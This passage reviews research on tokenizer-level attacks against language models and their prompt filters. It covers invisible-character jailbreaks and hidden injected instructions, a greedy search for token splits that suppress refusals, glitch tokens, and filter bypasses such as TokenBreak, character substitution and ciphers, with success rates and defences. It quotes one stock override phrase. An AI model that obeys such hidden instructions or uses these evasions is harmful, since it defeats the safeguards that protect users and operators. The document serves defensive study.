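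Gao and colleagues added 800 or 1,200 invisible variation selectors to each of 50 harmful questions. An automated search chose selectors that made the model more likely to begin a compliant answer, and they did not encode a message. The table gives the attack success rates, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Question unchanged | Random selectors added | Selectors chosen by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
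| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The baselines make this stronger evidence than most. Random selectors had little effect on the two Llama models, so an accidental run of invisible characters is unlikely to break their refusals. The attack on those models depended on the search, which needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. Anyone can read these from a downloaded model, but many closed services withhold them. The researchers also sampled several answers per question, which raises the success rate. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

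Software can easily detect the invisible suffix. Its 800 selectors, at four tokens each, add 3,200 tokens to a question of perhaps a dozen words, so a program that compares the number of tokens with the number of visible characters would flag it.

The same method had a 100% success rate on all four models in a prompt injection test. The attacker's instruction, which told the model to drop its task and check a text for spam, was visible to anyone reading the document. The selectors only made the model more likely to follow it.

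### Instructions that only the model can read

Invisible characters can also encode the instruction itself. Graves tested this in Reverse CAPTCHA with 30 trivia questions. Each question had a correct answer, but hidden text told the model to give a different one, for example "Reply VIOLET". Graves counted a response as compliant if it gave only the hidden answer.

The test used two encodings. The first writes each character as eight bits, with a zero width space for 0 and a zero width non-joiner for 1, so the twelve characters of "Reply VIOLET" become 96 invisible ones. The second replaces each character with one invisible tag character, so the same text needs only twelve.

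Graves also varied how much the system prompt told the model:

| Hint level | System prompt | Hidden text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | Does not mention hidden text | "Reply" and a word |
| Code points | Names the invisible characters and says they encode an instruction | The same |
| Full rules | Explains how to decode them | The same |
| Full rules with injection | Explains how to decode them | An order to ignore all previous instructions and give the hidden answer |

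Two encodings at four levels, plus a control with no hidden text, make nine versions of each question and 270 test cases. Five models answered them repeatedly, with and without a tool for running Python code, for a total of 8,308 outputs. Across all the hint levels, compliance was as follows:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
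| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helps because invisible text is much easier to decode with a program. For example, a model can use Python to subtract a fixed number from each tag character's code and get ordinary letters. But the tool was not enough without hints. Compliance was between 0% and 11% with the tool alone and at most 1.1% with neither. With both, compliance reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

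An attacker who controls only the hidden text in a web page or an email can't add a hint to the system prompt explaining how to decode it. Graves assumes a stronger attacker who also writes something the model trusts, such as the description of a tool or plugin. The weaker attacker could put the decoding rules in the visible part of the web page, but then a human reader could see that something was wrong. Three of the four levels include hints, so the 71.2% mostly measures what Claude Sonnet 4 could do when the code was explained to it. The results without hints are the relevant ones for an ordinary poisoned document.

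With the injection wording, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is uneven because the models always had the full rules with the injection wording, but sometimes had only weak hints or none with the plainer wording. That lowers the plainer wording's average and may account for Sonnet's rise. The falls are more convincing because they happened despite this imbalance.

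The two companies' models also did better with different encodings. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the instructions in tag characters and 48–68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suggests that the tokenizers or the training data differ, but did not test this. A byte-level tokenizer can make hidden text harder to read without removing any of it, so tokenizers may not explain a gap this large. A simpler possibility is that OpenAI's software deleted tag characters before they reached the model, which would give a score near zero regardless of the model's ability.

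### Results on newer models

Newer models have since replaced the five in Reverse CAPTCHA, and the low rates without hints do not hold for all of them. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a classroom use. A teacher uses tag characters to hide a request in an assignment, asking the model to open with a reminder about honest work and close with a fixed code. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and hands in the reply, the code reveals the copying.

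In August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden request in six out of six trials, with no hint about the encoding. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react, and the researchers infer that OpenAI's chat product removes the characters. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text, did not act on it, and reported it to the user.

The task may explain part of the contrast with Reverse CAPTCHA. Adding a line to an essay doesn't conflict with writing the essay, whereas the hidden trivia answer was always wrong. But when the researchers added a visible instruction to include no reminders and no closing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the invisible text in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five, while Gemini 3.6 Flash obeyed the visible instruction every time. Telling the model to ignore any instructions inside the pasted text worked much better, and each model then followed the invisible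 text at most once. Six trials on two assignments are too few to give precise rates, but they do show that some recent models read and obey tag characters unprompted.

Smaller open models mostly can't read text written in tag characters. Aiersilan and colleagues got no response from Llama 3 and concluded that the characters are lost in tokenization. That is doubtful, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer turns variation selectors, which are in the same region of Unicode, into tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, could read text in tag characters. More likely, the model receives the tokens but can't make sense of them. If so, it is safe here because its ability is limited, and a more capable successor may not be.

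### What stripping the characters would cost

Deleting invisible characters before the tokenizer runs would stop both hidden instructions and the variation-selector attack. This has little downside for software that handles only English, but it is difficult to decide which characters to delete.

No complete list of invisible characters exists, partly because visibility depends on the program that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of the 235 characters that Unicode classes as "control" or "format", in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace, though the paper cautions that the result could change in other settings. A filter based on these two classes would miss all variation selectors, which Unicode groups with accents as "marks".

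Tag characters are the easiest to filter. Graves recommends removing the whole block, which would turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into the same plain black flag. Other national flags use different characters and would be unaffected. A filter can avoid even this small loss by keeping the three valid flag sequences and deleting every other tag character, which still prevents an attacker from writing a sentence in tag characters.

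Deleting every variation selector would turn some colour emoji into plain symbols and could change the form of a character that a Japanese family uses in its name. A filter can instead keep one selector after a character if the pair is on Unicode's list of valid combinations, which would reduce a run of 800 selectors to at most one.

Zero-width characters are hard to filter because Sinhala and Persian need them to spell ordinary words, and many emoji need them too. Without the joiner, the emoji for a woman who works with computers becomes a woman and a laptop. Graves therefore recommends that filters look for the patterns that encodings produce, such as long runs of zero-width characters. A rule could also allow joiners only in emoji and in scripts that use them. This would catch the 96 zero-width characters that encode "Reply VIOLET", but an attacker could still spread a few bits through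 a long Persian text. None of these experiments measured how stripping these characters changes a model's answers in Persian or Sinhala, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Deletion does not protect against homoglyphs, which are real letters. Boucher and colleagues tried a more general defence that turned each text into an image and read it back with character recognition software. On their translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it.

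## Experiments with unusual token splits and rarely trained tokens

A tokenizer can cause failures even when the text contains only ordinary characters. The model may receive a familiar word split in an unusual way, or a token that almost never appeared in its training data.

### How well models read unusual splits

Geh and colleagues measure the distance between two splits by counting the new tokens needed to turn one into the other. For example, the distance from [p, enguin] to [peng, uin] is 2 because both tokens in the second split are new. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, sampled 128 splits at each distance from the canonical one, and tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew, and splits close to the canonical one reduced it only slightly.

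*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test than those fifteen questions, using 20 standard benchmarks. Each model received text split at random into finer tokens than the canonical split, and also text split into one token per character, the extreme case. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random split | One token per character |
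| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some losses were much larger than these averages. Under random splits, OLMo 2's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 48.4%. Some unusual splits improved performance. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes [123, 456, 7]. Grouping them from the right gives [1, 234, 567], which lines up with thousands and millions. This change raised accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

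The robustness comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Models without it produced garbled text when their input was split into one token per character. Zheng and colleagues think that models read an unusual split as a misspelling. In their tests, two Llama 3.1 models could repeat more than 90% of oddly split words correctly. But when the models were given a misspelled word and a correct word in an unusual split, they did little better than guessing at which was misspelled. A model without instruction tuning continues in the same garbled style, while a tuned one has learned to answer sloppily written questions in clean prose. When the researchers left the chat template out of the tuning, the share of recognizable English words in the answers dropped from 79% to 7%.

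Models handle unusual token splits better in English than in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. The main comparison excludes nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's canonical split is already close to one token per character there.

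### Searching for a split that gets past refusals

An attack that splits a harmful request into unusual tokens can work only if the model still understands the request. Geh and colleagues first sampled random splits of a single harmful request. Compliance was generally lowest at the canonical split and rose with distance from it. For Llama 3, compliance fell again at large distances, perhaps because the model understood less of the request.

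They then replaced random sampling with a greedy search:

1. Start from a random split of the request.
2. Sample 128 of its neighbours, the splits at distance 2.
3. For each neighbour, compute the probability that the model begins its reply with a chosen compliant opening.
4. Keep the neighbour with the highest probability and repeat from there.

Such steps can reach any split of the text, because a single step can undo or redo any one merge. The search may still stop at a split that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

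The researchers ran the search on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). They sampled 32 replies per request. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

| Model | Split | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | Canonical | 1.06% | 5.12% | 9.72% |
| Llama 3 | Found by search | 23.65% | 39.41% | 27.22% |
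| Gemma 2 | Canonical | 0.55% | 0.09% | 7.36% |
| Gemma 2 | Found by search | 6.14% | 1.44% | 11.46% |
| OLMo 2 | Canonical | 0.29% | 0.88% | 8.54% |
| OLMo 2 | Found by search | 10.79% | 8.97% | 13.40% |

The attack raised the rate in all nine comparisons, but its strength varied a lot. On Gemma 2 it was much weaker than AutoDAN, an older attack that adds text around the request. AutoDAN reached 49.30% on AdvBench with that model. Combining the two attacks raised OLMo 2's rate on AdvBench to 55.07%, compared with 18.49% for AutoDAN alone. On Llama 3 the combination reached only 6.23%, well below the rate for unusual splits alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training covered known jailbreak texts, so adding such text would make a refusal more likely.

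Llama Guard, a safety classifier, uses the same tokenizer as Llama 3. The splits found for Llama 3 also raised the share of AdvBench requests that Llama Guard wrongly classified as safe, from 3.27% to 16.15%.

### Who can choose the split

The search requires the model's output probabilities and a way to submit token ids, which most hosted services don't offer. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can't choose how the text is split into tokens either.

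Geh and colleagues took harmless requests such as "How do I make apple pie?" and appended an instruction to print an offensive sentence. Splitting the instruction into unusual tokens raised the average success rate on the three models from 6–37% to 48–77%. This result is limited in practice because the attacker has to add token ids to someone else's prompt, which requires access to the software that builds the prompt.

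Converting an attack from token ids to text can also break it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for testing models, points out that earlier tools encoded the attacker's text in isolation to check that it produced the same tokens again. This check misses merges with neighbouring text. With the small vocabulary from the first section, the tokenizer leaves "t" and "ea" unchanged when it encodes each alone, but merges them into "tea" when they are side by side.

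The attack therefore mainly concerns open-weight models and services that accept token ids. People who run a model on their own computer can already fine-tune its refusals away, so the attack gives them little new ability. It poses a greater risk to public services that accept ids. TokenBreak, an attack on prompt filters, works through plain text because it changes the spelling of words.

### A replication and a defence

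In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) repeated the attack on OLMo 2 7B with 200 AdvBench requests. The model gave harmful answers to none of the canonical splits and to 40.0% of the splits found by search. Random splits with 21 to 40 extra tokens succeeded in 22.8% of attempts, so an attacker who can submit token ids doesn't need the output probabilities.

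The 40.0% is not directly comparable with the earlier 10.79% because the new study used a different judge, Llama Guard, which labels each answer safe or unsafe. Llama Guard is too strict. Wolf and colleagues read 56 answers that it had labeled unsafe and found that only 39 complied with the harmful request. If the same error rate applied to the main result, the 40.0% would fall to about 28%, but this correction is rough because the 56 answers came from an earlier version of the experiment.

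That earlier version had reported a success rate of 56.5%. The researchers then found two chat-template mistakes in the OLMo 2 part of the published attack code. The search left out a line break, and the model had to answer without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The original OLMo 2 results may also be inaccurate if they came from the same code.

In the replication, Wolf and colleagues also examined why refusals fail. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal state. It recognized every harmful request in the canonical split, 60.3% in random splits and 31.7% in the attacker's splits. A second classifier, which identified the topic of the request, did no worse on the attacker's splits than on random ones, so the search had apparently found splits that suppress the model's refusal signal in particular. When the researchers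 added the signal back, the model refused 78.7% of the attacks that had worked.

One possible defence is to train on varied splits. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When the model was trained on canonical splits, random splits reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. Training on random splits made it much more robust without lowering its accuracy on canonical splits. These were question-answering tests, so they don't show whether this training improves refusals.

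Wolf and colleagues tested refusals. They gave a frozen copy of the model each prompt in the canonical split, then trained the model to match the copy's next-word predictions when the same prompt was split randomly. The random splits had 3.6 times as many tokens on average. The attacker ran a new search against each trained model, which is a more demanding test than reusing old attacks.

| Training of OLMo 2 7B | Attack success rate |
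| --- | --- |
| None | 40.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless prompts, canonical splits | 50.0% |
| Matching the reference, harmless prompts only | 31.5% |
| Matching the reference, harmless and harmful prompts, splits close to canonical | 16.5% |
| Matching the reference, harmless and harmful prompts, splits far from canonical | 2.0% |

The best version hardly changed how often OLMo 2 refused safe prompts that sound dangerous. But on a smaller Llama model, the same training lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 7.5 percentage points. It also made OLMo 2 and a Gemma model more vulnerable to BEAST, an attack that appends a string of odd text. A variant of the training that matches internal states instead of predicted words made both attacks less effective on all three models, though it lowered benchmark scores more on the two smaller ones.

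A side experiment with misspellings is the most relevant result for attackers who can send only text. Replacing eight random characters in each harmful request raised the unprotected model's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. After the defensive training, the rate was at most 1%, although the training had included no misspellings. This fits the idea that models process unusual splits and misspellings similarly.

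### When the model writes an unusual split

A model generates its output one token at a time, and those tokens may differ from the canonical split, which is the one the tokenizer would produce from the same text. For example, a model might write the answer 521 as three tokens, 5, 2 and 1. It then performs a separate round of computation for each digit and can use the earlier digits when generating the later ones. If the log stores only text and an analyst tokenizes it again, the tokenizer may return 521 as a single token. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the model produced the whole number in one step, and any measurement of the model's internal state on the retokenized text would describe a different sequence from the one the model generated.

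Ordinary models rarely produce unusual token splits in their output. Zheng and colleagues found that models answer in canonical tokens even when the prompt is split unusually. Wolf and colleagues measured about one unusual token in 10,000 in the output of an OLMo 2 model fine-tuned only on canonical text. If such tokens occur independently, a 1,000-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 63% chance.

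Training a model on varied token splits to make it more robust can greatly increase how often it writes unusual splits. If the training varies the splits of the answers as well as the prompts, the model learns to imitate the variation. When a text has four equally likely splits, for example, the model can't predict which one will be used, so the training loss stays at least ln 4 ≈ 1.39 above the loss for the text itself. The model minimizes its loss by producing each split a quarter of the time. In the experiments, models trained this way with heavy variation wrote between 42% and 92% of their tokens in unusual splits. Varying only the prompts kept the rate below 0.1%. Logging the token ids along with the text preserves the actual splits for any model.

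### How a vocabulary gets tokens that the model never learns

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller sample of text than the model's training data. A string that is frequent in the sample can get its own token, but if the training data contains it rarely or never, the model has little or no chance to learn what the token means. People often call these undertrained tokens "glitch tokens".

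The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to such tokens in 2023. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo developed an automatic way to find them. They confirmed this token as a problem in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data, but not in GPT-2 itself.

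A very small amount of text can create a rarely trained token. Using tokenizer data published by the developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document. The document repeated a run of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. To build the token " TheNitromeFan", another username, GPT-2's tokenizer first had to create " TheNitrome". The tokenizer rarely produces this fragment because the longer token nearly always replaces it.

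### Detecting rarely trained tokens

The detection method uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. A model has one set for reading tokens and another for predicting them, though some use the same set for both.

At each training step, the model lowers the predicted probability of tokens that are not the correct next one. Tokens that never occur all receive similar adjustments, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set T of tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders, and average their output embeddings E:

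u = (1/|T|) × Σ E_i, summed over all i in T

They then compute the cosine distance between this average and the embedding of every token i:

C_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ × ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means the token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and u were (−1, 0), a token at (−2, 0.1) would have a distance of about 0.001 and look untrained, while one at (1, 1) would have a distance of about 1.7.

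A simpler test, which needs no reference set, works for models whose input embeddings are separate from their output embeddings. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every training step. If a token never appears in the training data, its input embedding gets no other updates and shrinks towards zero, so a very small embedding length, ‖E_i‖, indicates such a token.

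Both tests only produce candidates, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, and the measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. When they ran the repetition test on the whole vocabulary, they found 191 tokens, 175 of which were among the most suspicious 2%.

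| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, with small changes | 178 of 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | An OpenAI tokenizer, extended | 556 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | The same OpenAI tokenizer, extended further | 2,450 of 2,966 |

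GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. This supports the view that the main cause is a mismatch between tokenizer and training data. Other factors also matter, since Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B only 800 with the same vocabulary.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the counts don't carry over to newer ones because a new tokenizer or training corpus changes which tokens are rarely trained. For example, some candidate tokens caused problems in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none of them did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

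### Odd behaviour and demonstrated harm

Unlike unusual splits, rarely trained tokens can be triggered by anyone who types the string. They can also appear by accident in a document the model processes.

The documented effects of rarely trained tokens are mostly odd answers. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. The models replaced the string with something else and then couldn't tell the two apart, or started repeating themselves. In GPT-4o, one Chinese character seemed to make the model end its answer. Such failures could disrupt an application that has to copy names or code exactly, and someone could plant such a string in a document to cut its summary short.

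The researchers also mention that these rarely trained tokens might help an attacker get around a model's safeguards, but they did not test this. Experiments with unusual splits did measure increases in harmful answers, but they relied on a kind of access that most attackers don't have.

A configuration error in StarCoder2 could be more serious than a token the model hasn't learned. Its tokenizer has no token for the byte F1 and inserts the reserved end-of-text token when a text contains that byte. UTF-8 uses F1 only for code points that have no assigned characters yet, so ordinary writing won't contain it. But someone could include one of those code points on purpose to produce the end-of-text token without typing its marker, and a filter that searches for the marker's spelling would miss it.

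## Experiments on filters that screen prompts

A prompt filter is usually a separate classifier, much smaller than the model it protects, because it has to check every message quickly and with little compute. It has its own tokenizer and training data. An attacker can therefore look for wording that the model can interpret but the filter can't. Many filters pass anything they don't recognize as harmful, so such wording gets through.

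### Where the filter and the model differ

*Mind the Gap* (2026) studied a tokenizer mismatch between an image generator that uses byte-level BPE and a prompt filter that uses WordPiece. Some homoglyphs make the filter's tokenizer replace a whole word with an "unknown" placeholder. The generator's tokenizer still produces fragments of the word, from which the generator can often recover the meaning. Homoglyphs that triggered the placeholder changed the filter's verdict from unsafe to safe in 63.3% of cases.

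Filters also have less capacity than the chat models behind them, which usually have billions of parameters. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes a filter with 22 million. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard*, the filter reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends scanning longer prompts in segments. If an instruction spans two segments, neither scan covers all of it.

Larger filters have the same problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fine-tuned its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 into a filter for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not decode but Claude Opus 4.5, also a larger model, could.

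Training data can also leave gaps in a filter. The security company Robust Intelligence compared Meta's first Prompt Guard, token by token, with the Microsoft model that Meta built it from. SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reports that training strongly changed how the filter represented words such as "poem", which occurs in a known attack, but barely changed how it represented single English letters. Putting spaces between the letters of a prompt was therefore enough to defeat the filter.

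### Token smuggling from 2023 to 2026

Token smuggling means splitting, encoding or misspelling a request so that the filter receives fragments and the model reassembles them. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) uses the term only for splitting. Alex Albert used the term for a GPT-4 jailbreak published in March 2023.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already shown the idea in February, in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. In a harmless demonstration, they gave ChatGPT the strings "Write a Twitter thread" and " on inflation" under separate names and asked it to join them and respond, which it did. They then tested 25 misuse scenarios against OpenAI's filters. Misspelled requests got through in every scenario, and split requests got through in 92% of the scenarios where the filters had stopped the plain version.

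Only 12 of the 25 scenarios could show an attack defeating a filter, because the filters also passed every plain request for scams and fake product promotion, and 60% of those for phishing. OpenAI later blocked many of the exact prompts, though modified versions still worked.

Simple ciphers now do badly against the best-protected services. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, and applied them to 25 harmful biology prompts. For most of the jailbreaks, Anthropic's deployed filter blocked nearly all attempts. A filter can block an enciphered message without decoding it by learning to treat enciphered text as suspicious.

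Some complex ciphers got 52–92% of prompts past the filter, but they reduced the models' accuracy on benchmark questions by about a third. Developers can't count on this loss to limit the damage. Averaged over all the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

Stronger models can also learn a new cipher from the conversation. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) taught models to communicate in ciphers that replace each letter with another. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, such ciphers, far too many to include in a filter's training data. Older models such as GPT-4 produced gibberish, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 answered harmful requests. GPT-5.5 did so only when Rivasseau added a known jailbreak, and the result on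 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was minimal.

That result is weaker evidence about filters than it appears. Claude Sonnet 4, the easiest target, is not among the models that Zhu and colleagues list as protected by Anthropic's strongest filters. Rivasseau also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, the models first wrote the request in plain English, and the cipher no longer stopped them from refusing.

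Splitting the input still helps attacks get past some filters. In a local test with input filters on, *MetaBreak* (2025) used splitting to reduce the rate at which the filters flagged its attack by 42.9%.

### TokenBreak and the effect of one added letter

The TokenBreak attack needs no cipher or unusual characters. Evans, Schulz and Yeung discovered it at the security company HiddenLayer when they changed "instructions" to "finstructions" in a well-known prompt injection (*The TokenBreak Attack*, 2025). The filter let the new version through, and the model behind it responded as it had to the original.

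The extra letter changes where the tokenizer splits the word. BPE splits "finstructions" into [fin, struct, ions] and WordPiece splits it into [fins, truct, ions]. With either split, a filter that has learned to treat the token "instruction" as a warning sign never receives that token. Unigram keeps "instruction" as a single token.

Adding an s to "lottery" to make "slottery" can prevent a tokenizer from producing the token "lottery". If BPE learned the merge s + l early, from words such as "slow" and "sleep", it joins the l to the s, and the token "lottery" can no longer form. WordPiece may take "slot" as the longest vocabulary entry at the start of the word, which leaves "tery" to be tokenized separately.

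Suppose a Unigram tokenizer assigns "s" a probability of 0.01, "lottery" and "slot" 0.0001 each, and "tery" 0.000001. Then [s, lottery] scores 10^−6 and [slot, tery] scores 10^−10, so the tokenizer picks the split that keeps "lottery" whole. A spam filter trained on that token can still react to it.

*TokenBreak* (2025), the full paper, tested nine classifiers for prompt injection, toxic language and spam. The results followed the tokenizer:

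| Model family of the filter | Tokenizer | Vulnerable to added letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, DistilBERT | WordPiece | Yes |
| RoBERTa | BPE | Yes |
| DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram | No |

Evans and colleagues could predict from a filter's model family whether the attack would work. They also checked that a chat model still understood the altered prompts, but none of these trials led to a harmful output or action. Spam and toxic messages target people, who can easily read "slottery".

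The simplest remedy is to choose a filter with a Unigram tokenizer. For operators who can't replace their filter, *TokenBreak* proposes passing the text through a Unigram tokenizer first and giving the pieces to the filter's own tokenizer. For "slottery", the filter would receive "s" and "lottery" instead of "slot" and "tery". This needs no retraining and lowered the attack's mean success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%.

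So more than a third of the original success rate remained. Unigram is also vulnerable because it chooses splits based on token probabilities, and an attacker can look for an alteration that makes a harmful word's broken split more probable. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, confused Prompt Guard 2, which uses Unigram, even though Meta had refined its tokenization to resist added spaces and fragmented tokens.

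### Results for six guardrails

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's hosted Azure Prompt Shield and five filters that anyone can download. The researchers altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks with twelve character-level techniques, including homoglyphs, reversed text and digits in place of letters. The table compares the share of altered prompts that each filter missed, averaged over the techniques, with the share it missed when the prompts were unaltered.

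| Filter | Injections missed, plain | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, plain | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.92% | 87.95% | 0% | 91.67% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 1.29% | 51.39% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | not tested | not tested |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% | 71.98% | 10.26% | 60.15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% | 70.44% | 0% | 73.08% |
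| Nvidia NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 12.83% | 72.54% |

Hackett and colleagues count every altered prompt that gets through as a success, even if the filter would have missed the original, so the plain-text columns are needed to interpret the success rates. Protect AI v1, for example, missed most unaltered injections. For injections the comparison is only approximate, because the plain-text percentages are consistent with a set of 650 prompts, the size of the set before the researchers removed the jailbreaks.

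Both Protect AI filters started from DeBERTa-v3, which has a Unigram tokenizer, but the first missed 77% of injections with altered characters and the second missed 20%. A Unigram tokenizer therefore doesn't reliably protect a filter against character changes, and training seems to account for much of the difference between the two filters. Resistance to strange characters also doesn't carry over to other changes. When Hackett and colleagues replaced or misspelled selected words instead, Protect AI v2 missed 67.87% of the injections, while Meta Prompt Guard missed only 2.76%.

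To succeed, an attack must pass the filter and still work on the model behind it. The most successful technique at passing the filters, which hides the text in variation selectors behind an emoji, got past them every time. But the model behind them was GPT-4o-mini, which followed instructions in other invisible characters at most 1.6% of the time in Graves's experiments. Some word changes also altered the meaning of the request. In one example counted as successful, "sensitive information" about a patient became "specific information". Hackett and colleagues checked some altered prompts but acknowledge that the field needs more rigorous measurements of whether such prompts still work.

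The researchers first told the vendors about these techniques in February 2024 and finished disclosure in April 2025, so current versions of the products may perform differently.

### What government testers found

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described tests of their safeguards by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers evaded the company's filters with ciphers and character substitutions. They also split harmful strings into harmless-looking pieces within a longer text. One of their universal jailbreaks (methods that work for most harmful questions in a field) led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching that exploit.

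Anthropic wrote that the findings helped its filters detect disguised content "regardless of encoding method". Zhu and colleagues later found that some complex ciphers still got most prompts through, which doesn't support so broad a statement.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. Some concerned configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these but did not say whether obfuscation was involved.

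The testers had help that ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic gave them direct access to its filters' scores, and OpenAI switched off account bans and let the testers read its safety monitor's reasoning. This help makes it easier to find weaknesses, so the results are a poor guide to how often outsiders find them. Neither company published success rates for these attacks on its misuse filters. The only rate OpenAI gives, about 50%, is for a separate attack on its ChatGPT Agent product, in which CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent. In their public statements, UK AISI and NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, refer readers to the companies' own accounts.

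### Cleaning the text before the filter

Normalization is the defence that takes the least effort. Hackett and colleagues didn't test it, but their list of techniques suggests which attacks it would stop. NFKC would undo full-width letters. Deleting invisible characters would remove text hidden in emoji or tag characters, and a look-alike table would catch many homoglyphs. Stripping accents would undo two more techniques but would also damage ordinary words in many languages. None of these steps would undo reversed text or digits in place of letters, both of which got past the filters about 80% of the time or more. The operator also has to send the model the cleaned text, not the original.

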